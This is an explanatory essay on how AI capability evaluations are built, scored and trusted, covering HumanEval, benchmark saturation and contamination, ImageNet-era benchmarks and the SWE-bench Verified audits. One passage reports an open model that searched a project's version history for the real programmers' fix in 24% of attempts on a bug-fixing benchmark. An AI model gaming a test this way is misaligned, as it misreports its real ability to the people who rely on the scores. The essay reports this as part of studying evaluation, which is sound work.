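# How evaluations of AI capabilities are chosen, run and agreed on, and how they direct research

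## What an evaluation is and why it can direct research

An evaluation of an AI model, or eval, is a set of tasks together with a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs or whole professional assignments. A benchmark is an evaluation that many groups share so that they can compare their models. Laboratories judge their own progress largely by these scores. Many researchers go further and think that the choice of what to measure influences what people then work on. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), opens with the claim that benchmarks help decide which improvements count as useful and that they set the direction of later research. How far that is true depends partly on how a test is built and run,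 because researchers who are guided by a score are also guided by its flaws.

### One coding task from prompt to score

HumanEval is a small evaluation that OpenAI published in 2021 alongside Codex, a model for writing code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes its 164 short programming problems, which the researchers wrote by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied Codex's training data, already held solutions to many published problems. One of the easiest is to write a Python function called `incr_list`. The model receives a prompt containing the function's first line, a one-sentence description (return the list with every element increased by 1) and two worked examples, the first of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The task consists of this prompt and its accompanying checks.

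The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model in a test. For HumanEval, it only sends the prompt, collects the model's output, cuts it off where the model begins another function, and runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed environment where bad code can do no damage. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, the version in the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, adds an instruction to implement the function and return only code. Harnesses matter far more for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, because the harness also supplies the tools and memory and sets the retries and time limits. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness on one popular coding benchmark moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

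A model can correctly complete `incr_list` with one line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, but the answer must then be graded. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. HumanEval uses unit tests, which are short programs that call the function on chosen inputs and compare what it returns with what it should return. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and an answer must pass every test for its problem. Chen and colleagues preferred unit tests to comparing answers with a reference solution because very different programs can do the same job.

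The metric turns passes and failures into a single number. HumanEval's is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, the tester generates n attempts (n being at least k), counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k contains only failures. Suppose a model makes five attempts and gets one right. Of the ten possible pairs of attempts, six contain no correct answer, so pass@2 for that problem is 0.4.

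The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, changes the result a great deal. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. It solved `incr_list` in about nine of every ten attempts. On one of the hardest problems, which involves unscrambling a string, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, so 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

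Grading can also go wrong. HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order, and it still passed the original tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found the error by generating about 80 times as many tests for the benchmark. Scores were up to 28.9% lower on the enlarged version, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT scored higher than it did.

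### What a model scored, what it can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, while a score records what it did in one test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a term from social science and calls a capability a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, researchers can't measure directly and have to infer from indicators. For instance, if several mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models.

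Inferring a model's capability from its score requires elicitation, the effort to make the model show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out and what more effort would have drawn out. With Codex, for example, further training on correct, self-contained functions raised the single-attempt score from 28.8% to 37.7%. Generating 100 answers and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability raised the score to 44.5%. Keeping any answer that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%, but a user without tests could not do this.

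The gap also complicates comparisons between models. *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024), an essay from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behavior, gives an example from late 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using a new way of combining sampled answers. When both models used a majority vote over 32 answers instead, GPT-4 was ahead. Days later Microsoft published another prompting method, and the record changed hands again without a new model.

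A low score can also come from a broken test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that a researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Solving a problem without cheating shows that a model is able to solve it, but a failure may be due to the model, the harness or the grader.

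Evaluations can also measure what a model tends to do, which is different from what it can do. Anthropic built tests for web search in its chatbot in which some questions called for a search, such as one about the weather, and others did not, such as who founded Apple. The model could handle both kinds, and the tests measured which questions it chose to look up. The team needed both kinds because training against only the first could have produced a model that searched for nearly everything. A tester should push the model as hard as possible when measuring a capability, but should use ordinary conditions when measuring a tendency, because pushing the model changes the behavior under study.

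### Uses inside a laboratory

Laboratories use evaluations mostly before they publish any results. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture on how laboratories train and test models, Lambert says that every training decision in his course is settled by benchmark numbers, namely which mixture of data to use, which settings, and which checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) to release. By his account, laboratories hill-climb on about 50 priority evaluations, meaning that they repeatedly change a model or method and keep the changes that raise a chosen score, and they publish results on a subset at the end. Product teams work in a similar way. Anthropic advises them to start with tasks that an agent mostly fails, and to keep those tasks after the agent has mastered them to check that later versions have not got worse.

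When a laboratory launches a model, it shows a table of scores, usually beside its rivals' scores. This is the most visible use of evaluations and perhaps the least reliable, because each laboratory runs the tests its own way. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark, while Anthropic ran the full set but changed the number of trials and the reasoning settings from one model to the next.

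Evaluations also trigger safety rules. Several laboratories have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. In early 2024, Apollo Research pointed out that such policies depend on evals and argued that the methods were too immature to support them. A company launching a model gains from drawing out everything it can do on coding tests, but has no commercial reason to do the same on a test where a high score would oblige it to delay the release.

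### Wei's argument that evaluations steer research

Jason Wei's 2024 essay *Successful language model evals* is a much-cited statement of the claim that evaluations, or evals, direct research. Wei, who had earlier created a multilingual mathematics benchmark at Google, argues that evals are incentives for the research community and that breakthroughs often go together with a large jump on some eval. He concludes that a key job of a team lead is to dictate which eval the team optimizes. Wei ends the essay by writing that good evals, if people have bought into them, "are the objective function for AI researchers". In machine learning, an objective function is the quantity that a training algorithm adjusts a model to improve.

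Wei supports this with examples. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, encouraged work on reasoning, and papers on chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its steps before it answers) used it to show their gains. HumanEval played a similar role for code. But Wei defines a successful eval as one that breakthrough papers use and the community trusts, so breakthroughs and successful evals are partly linked by definition. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Lambert describes popular benchmarks as reflections of the training practice of their time, which suggests they are more effects than causes. HumanEval fits that description fairly well, since Chen and colleagues had seen that GPT-3 could write simple programs, set out to train a specialized model, and wrote the test to measure it. Wei gives a similar account of coding, in which OpenAI invested heavily first and wider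 interest followed the success of products such as GitHub Copilot. A benchmark may therefore start a line of research or attract people to one that already exists.

The more practical half of the essay is about why researchers abandon an eval or never adopt it. Wei lists seven faults. With too few examples, the score fluctuates between checkpoints, so Wei recommends at least 1,000. Errors in the answer key make researchers distrust the eval. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering test, when GPT-4 had become so good that a disagreement with the key more often meant that the key was wrong. Bad grading can lead a researcher who finds one unfair mark to dismiss the whole eval. The first version of HELM, a broad suite from Stanford, was too complicated because it had too many metrics, and Wei could think of no great eval without a single-number score. BIG-Bench, a very large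 collection of tasks, took too much work to run. Some tasks matter too little for researchers to care about, and Wei's examples are closing parentheses and recommending movies, both from Wei's own benchmark. Finally, models may reach the top scores too quickly, which leaves no room to show a large gain.

These are tendencies at best. HumanEval is on Wei's list of successes even though it has only 164 problems, far below Wei's minimum, and its grader passed wrong answers. Nearly all the faults concern whether an eval is convenient to use or trusted, so an eval could avoid every one of them and still measure something other than what its name suggests.

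Evals also spread for reasons other than merit. Wei recommends offering to run an eval on other people's models, because those whose models do well will promote it. He also recommends winning over managers, who will ask their teams to run an eval they like. His mathematics benchmark gained some popularity in another Google team after he worked on it with a colleague there, though he says he chose the colleague because he enjoyed his company, not to publicize the benchmark.

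### Saturation, contamination, construct validity and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score anyone has observed. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, more often in older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but having experts assemble them seemed to help. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that after several frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) passed 90% on MMLU, the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on it. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said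 that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and very good ones in a year or two.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, found HumanEval problems in a popular public dataset for training models to code. Keeping test questions private guards against this but makes an eval harder for others to use. Wei describes a compromise from the Stanford researcher Chris Manning, who suggests keeping one test set public and another private, and watching for models that do much better on the public one.

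Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest. Because the contest bans calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in their review offered any evidence of validity, and only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, which is the score or working time of people on the same tasks.

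Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Lambert notes that one open model, on a benchmark that asks for bug fixes, searched the project's version history for the fix the real programmers later made in 24% of its attempts. A team that tuned its model to raise that score could have been rewarding the search for answers along with debugging skill. Of the four problems, this one is the most closely tied to steering research, because the pressure on a benchmark grows with the attention it attracts.

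### Sampling noise

Even a sound test gives an uncertain score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an eval as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions.

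A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If a second model scores 83% on a separate draw of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 2.5 points. By the usual 95% standard, a lead must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is nearly 5 points in this case. Two equally good models would show a gap of 3 points or more almost a quarter of the time. With Wei's minimum of 1,000 questions, the lead would still have to be about 3.5 points.

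Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and part of the luck cancels out. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 2.5 points back to 1.8, and the 3-point lead falls just short of the standard. Averaging several answers to each question removes more noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used both methods to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 coding problems throughout training. One run looked better throughout, but treating the runs as separate samples did not show a clear difference. Comparing them problem by problem gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five neighboring checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

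The formula leaves out other sources of variation. Anthropic ran one model with one harness on the same set of command-line tasks, changing only the available memory and processing power. The score differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* advises skepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the setups match. Only 16% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Because of this noise, a team that hill-climbs will sometimes keep a change that did nothing and drop one that worked.

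### Four questions for any evaluation

Whether a particular evaluation steered research depends on four questions. The first is who chose the measure, and whether they had a model, product or policy that stood to gain from it. The second is whether the test elicited the ability or recorded only what a particular harness and amount of effort drew out. The third is who accepted the result, since a score that only its publisher believes is unlikely to redirect anyone else. The last and hardest is what research changed because of the evaluation. A rising score is weak evidence of such a change, because models improve on many tests at once. Better evidence would be people, money or methods going somewhere they would not otherwise have gone.

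## ImageNet, GLUE and MMLU: shared tests that concentrated research

Shared tests entered AI because DARPA, the US defense research agency, had funded the field since its early days and seen few of the promised results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. Researchers worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and their programs were scored on data they had not seen. ImageNet, for images, and GLUE, MMLU and GSM8K, for language, are four of the best-known benchmarks that follow or adapt this framework. They no longer distinguish the leading models from one another, but researchers have had years to study their effects.

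### The ImageNet competition

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published in 2009. Online workers checked the labels. An annual competition using 1,000 of ImageNet's categories began in 2010. The organizers later brought in 90 dog breeds to make the categories harder to tell apart. Entrants trained their programs on the same photographs, and the programs then had to name the main object in new ones. Each program could make five guesses per photograph and scored a point if the official label was among them.

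In 2012 AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, beat its competitors in the ImageNet competition by about 11 percentage points. AlexNet was a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions of numbers that are adjusted as it trains on examples. Its main rivals used rules designed by people to summarize the patterns in a picture, and training shaped only the last step. Neural networks soon took over the competition, and the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers also adopted several techniques because they raised ImageNet scores. One was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

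Researchers could give up the older methods quickly because the result was hard to dispute. Everyone had used the same training photographs and the same grader, so the gap had to come mostly from the method. With roughly 100 test images in each of 1,000 categories, the standard error of a score was only a little over a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap was also far too large to be luck. The older methods also lacked a theory that could justify keeping them. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that progress in AI has often owed less to explanatory theory than to experiments and benchmark results. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) add in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that a commitment to benchmarks let the field rely less on slower kinds of judgment, such as peer review.

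### From GLUE to MMLU and GSM8K

GLUE, released in 2018, played a role in language research similar to ImageNet's in image research. It combined existing datasets into one suite with an average score. A typical task is to determine whether one sentence implies another. In the same year Google released BERT, a model that learned from a large body of text and then received a little extra training for each task. BERT got the highest score on GLUE, and its successors had to do well on it too. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that every paper that proposed improvements to models of this kind and had more than 500 citations used GLUE. Scores rose so fast that GLUE's developers published a harder version, SuperGLUE, in 2019.

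MMLU followed in 2020. It has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and testers usually give them to a model in a prompt, without extra training for the task. This method suited the large general models that laboratories were starting to build. Outsiders could also follow the scores, and technology executives came to quote their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

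GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is on Wei's list of successful evals. The problems are hard to answer in one go because each takes several steps, but they are easy to grade because each answer is a single number. Wei was the lead author of the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. For GSM8K, the prompt contained eight worked solutions for the model to imitate. Google's PaLM model solved about 18% of the problems when the examples gave only final answers and about 57% when they showed the working. The model was the same in both cases, so the 39-point difference was an elicitation gap.

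GSM8K made this gain easy to see but left researchers free to choose their method. OpenAI, which created GSM8K, had used the same problems to study a different idea, in which a second model learns to check the first one's answers. The benchmark drew both groups' attention to the same weakness in language models and let them compare remedies.

### How few datasets a field uses

Koch and colleagues measured how narrowly research had concentrated. They used Papers With Code, a public catalog that links papers to the datasets they use, and downloaded it in June 2021. Their main analysis covered 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, with 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one:

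G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each. The formula gives 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

That is the median for the tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports similarly that about a fifth of the datasets first used in 2018 accounted for as many papers as all the rest. However, it used the same catalog, so it is not fully independent support.

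Many of the popular datasets were made for other tasks. In half of the computer vision tasks, datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers tested their models on data developed for that purpose. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses that the researchers could trace, with each dataset credited to the institution of its paper's last author.

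Language research was a partial exception. Researchers in the field created more datasets for their own tasks and borrowed fewer. Concentration rose more slowly there, or perhaps not at all, depending on the statistical model. This weakens the case for seeing GLUE as the language version of ImageNet, at least for the years up to 2020.

These counts of use also can't show that the twelve institutions decided what others studied. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks give such institutions a way to shape the research agenda, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their paper. Some concentration is also useful, because scores are comparable only if many groups use the same test, and few institutions can afford to build a large dataset.

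### The benchmark lottery

When a field relies on a few tests, the choice of tasks in them matters more. Dehghani and colleagues call the result a benchmark lottery, in which a method may win because it suits the accepted tasks rather than because it is better in general. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and ranked the models again on different subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and nearly 60 of the 70 top-three rankings disagreed.

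They found the same problem in image recognition when comparing 32 models on a suite of 19 visual tasks. A different model came first on ordinary photographs, on specialized images such as medical scans, and on tests of spatial structure. On a few individual tasks, models that ranked higher overall tended to rank lower.

Most of the SuperGLUE models were variations on one design, so many of them probably had similar scores, and small changes can easily reorder models with similar scores. An 11-point lead like AlexNet's is much harder to overturn. The lottery is therefore most worrying when a field is choosing among small improvements, which is what most papers offer.

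Dehghani and colleagues make a bolder argument, that GLUE's tasks may have steered researchers toward the Transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's chatbots. By their count, seven of the eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer because it can relate every word in one piece to every word in the other. They suggest that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on different designs, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition. They didn't run that experiment, so their argument shows only how GLUE could have steered research.

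Researchers find it hard to stop using a popular benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues describe reviewers who ask for results on the usual tests whether or not those tests fit the paper. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a simpler reason, which is that people want to compare a new model with earlier ones that were scored on the old test.

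### The case against general benchmarks, and Hardt's defense

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to what researchers conclude from the scores. They argue that a test can't stand for a general ability such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding", because any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices. They compare such tests to the museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. A Muppet visits the museum, which supposedly holds everything in the world, and finds rooms of arbitrary collections and a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. They name GLUE and ImageNet as benchmarks that people have treated as definitions of progress, far beyond what their makers intended, but accept that such tests are useful for narrower purposes.

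About a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, but the official answer key allows only one. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer". A program whose five guesses are miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets the point. If it instead guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier, it gets no point, even if the dog is sitting in a street with all those things around it.

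Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, accepts nearly all the standard criticisms of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, but they put it online and competed over it for years. By Goodhart's law, this should have made the scores worthless. Hardt argues that it didn't because benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and in the ImageNet period the rankings mostly stayed the same even when scores changed from one dataset to another.

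The best evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original process as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave workers the same kind of labeling task, and selected 10,000 images. They then tested models from the previous decade, including AlexNet and the best models of 2018.

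Every model did worse on the new test, most by 11 to 14 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess. With five guesses, the best model's drop equalled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed. The leader on the original test came third on the new one, while AlexNet was 64th on both and ResNet-152, a widely used network, was 21st on both.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three possible causes. The first is chance, which could explain about one point with 10,000 images. The second is that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images through years of trial and error. The third is that the new images were slightly harder. If fitting were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning. They lost less. The new scores followed a nearly straight line:

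new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scored 70% on the old test would be expected to score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%, so a ten-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new one. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost to their original level, which suggests that they had dropped because the new images were harder.

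Salaudeen and Hardt built *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset the size of ImageNet but deliberately different in other ways, from noisy web data. They trained six important model designs from the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about the same amount.

This is a good defense of ImageNet for choosing between methods, but it doesn't answer most of Raji and colleagues' objection. A score that falls 11 points on nearly identical photographs is a poor measure of general visual understanding. The defense is also limited because the models in these replications had mostly already succeeded on ImageNet. The ranking would not include a method that researchers dropped early because it did badly there, and nobody knows how well that method might have performed with the same effort.

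### What Hardt says is now broken

Hardt is less confident about tests of language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he thinks today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. The publisher's description of his 2026 book mentions two of the problems in his essay: benchmarks now influence how developers train models, which makes the models harder to compare, and people are running out of ways to test models that surpass them.

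Everyone in the ImageNet competition trained on the same data, but language models train on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, and some have been trained on many more exam-style questions than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model needn't have seen the actual test questions. The researchers don't regard it as cheating, but it distorts comparisons. On MMLU, newer models seemed better than older ones of the same scale, but the lead disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same preparation for the test.

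Model rankings have also become less stable than they were in the ImageNet years. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks that tested similar skills often ranked the models in contradictory orders. The rankings agreed much more when all the models were trained on the same benchmark-specific examples before each test.

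Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result for GSM8K and another set of mathematics problems without needing a separate training set. They trained each model on one solved problem, then on the remaining questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the models' rankings on the two sets largely matched. They also tested models that other groups had trained further for reasoning. On harder mathematics tests, those models had a reported average lead of about 27 points over the original model, and nearly all of it vanished when the original was trained in the same way. Models trained on the output of a stronger model kept an advantage. Much of the apparent progress in reasoning may therefore have been familiarity with the kind of question.

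Combining many tasks into one score causes a different problem. Suppose model B beats model A on two of three tasks, and a benchmark ranks models by their average place. B leads with an average of 1.33 to A's 1.67. If the benchmark then adds two weak models that finish last on the two tasks B won, but between A and B on the third, B's average becomes 2 and A's stays at 1.67. A now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can have this effect.

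He sees the last problem as existential. When models can answer questions better than the people grading them, other models have to help grade them, and these tend to favor their own answers. Researchers can correct for this with a sample of human judgments. But if the model under test is at least as good as the model judging it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

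### Did these benchmarks steer research or record it?

Rising scores can't show whether the ImageNet competition led the field to adopt neural networks, but the order of events helps a little. Benjamin Recht, who worked on the ImageNet replication, says in an essay reposted on longform.social that the competition is why the field uses neural networks instead of other methods. Many vision researchers did change methods after 2012, which is consistent with his claim. But neural networks were already doing well in speech recognition by then, and graphics chips had made them much faster to train. Neural networks also needed a great many labeled photographs to train on, and ImageNet supplied over a million. The photographs might have had much the same effect without a competition.

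A better way to judge whether a benchmark's contents set the direction of research is to ask whether the same designs would have won on other reasonable benchmarks. *ImageNot* suggests that they would have in ImageNet's case, at least for the designs that survived. The ImageNet competition probably mattered more for speed, because it convinced people in one year of something they might have argued over for several. GLUE may have had more influence on direction, if Dehghani and colleagues are right that its tasks suited Transformers. However, the Transformer dates from 2017, before GLUE, and Hardt attributes its success mainly to being easy to scale up.

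A benchmark that steers research, rather than only recording progress, should also have visible effects, such as work that improves scores on that test and hardly anything else. MMLU is the clearest example. The disappearance of newer models' lead suggests that developers had changed how they prepared models for this kind of exam but had added little to what a model of a given size could learn to do. Chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, helped on many kinds of problem besides GSM8K, so researchers would have had reason to adopt it whichever of those problems they had tried first.

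## SWE-bench and its successors: a coding standard adopted and withdrawn twice

Each HumanEval problem takes a few lines of code and involves no other files. But working programmers spend much of their time on large programs that other people wrote, looking for the few lines that cause a fault. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from that kind of work, and AI laboratories soon made it their standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. It then recommended a successor, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

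### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

On GitHub, people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests add tests to show that the change works. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and dropped any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

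The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it was before the fix, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that the real fix turned from failing to passing, along with others that passed both before and after that fix. The patch must pass all of them. In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the text (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that the patched function returns that expression.

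The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Its harness gave it one try at each task, using files that a search program had picked. In about two-thirds of the tasks, these included none of the files that the real fix changed. When the researchers supplied the right files, the score rose to 4.8%. Other groups then built harnesses that let a model browse files, make edits and run code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Building such harnesses became a research field, with SWE-bench as its common test.

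### Three reviews for each task

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous abilities in its models. A test that marks correct work as wrong makes a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is. OpenAI found several tasks with this problem. In one, the issue describes a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires the function to give a warning whose exact wording the developers settled on while discussing the pull request, so an agent that sees only the issue can't know it.

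To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 1,699 tasks at random and had 93 software developers check them. Three developers separately reviewed each task and rated two possible faults, a vague description and unfair tests, from 0 to 3. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the roughly 540 that remained, it kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a person more than an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

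GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Some of the difference came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 remaining tasks would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that within eighteen months SWE-bench Verified scores had become a regular part of launch posts, sales presentations and executive briefings.

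### The February 2026 audit of Verified

By early 2026 the top score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

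That percentage applies only to problems that o3 did not always solve. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%. The leading models may therefore have been within three points of the practical limit. Because the audit left out the problems that o3 always solved, it would have missed most tests that accept wrong answers.

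The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was narrow tests, which accept only one way of writing the solution. For example, the issue in problem 4551, from the Python code checker pylint, is a request for pylint's diagram program to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, even though the name does not appear in the issue. A model can make the diagrams work perfectly and still fail, because the tests stop with an import error before they check anything.

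Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests that were too wide, checking for behavior not mentioned in the description. SymPy's problem 18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the answer 0. With n = 5, p = 17 and a target of 17 × 17, 0 is a correct answer because 17 divides the target exactly. But the original pull request also fixed two other issues in the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

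OpenAI also found that models had memorized answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework in question, introduced this parameter around version 4.1, so the model had learned about the real fix.

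To look for memorization elsewhere, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per problem to try to draw out details of the answer. A separate model judged how much each one revealed, and another check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. GPT-5.2 supplied the exact condition that a Django fix had added. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code around a fix in an astronomy library. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, gave the line numbers of the change and the new pattern for checking usernames.

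These examples are hard to explain unless the code was in the models' training data. Some of it could have come from the projects themselves, which are public and popular, rather than from the benchmark, but that would raise their scores just as much. OpenAI published only a few strong examples and did not report how many of the 500 answers each model had memorized, so nobody can adjust the scores for memorization.

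### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

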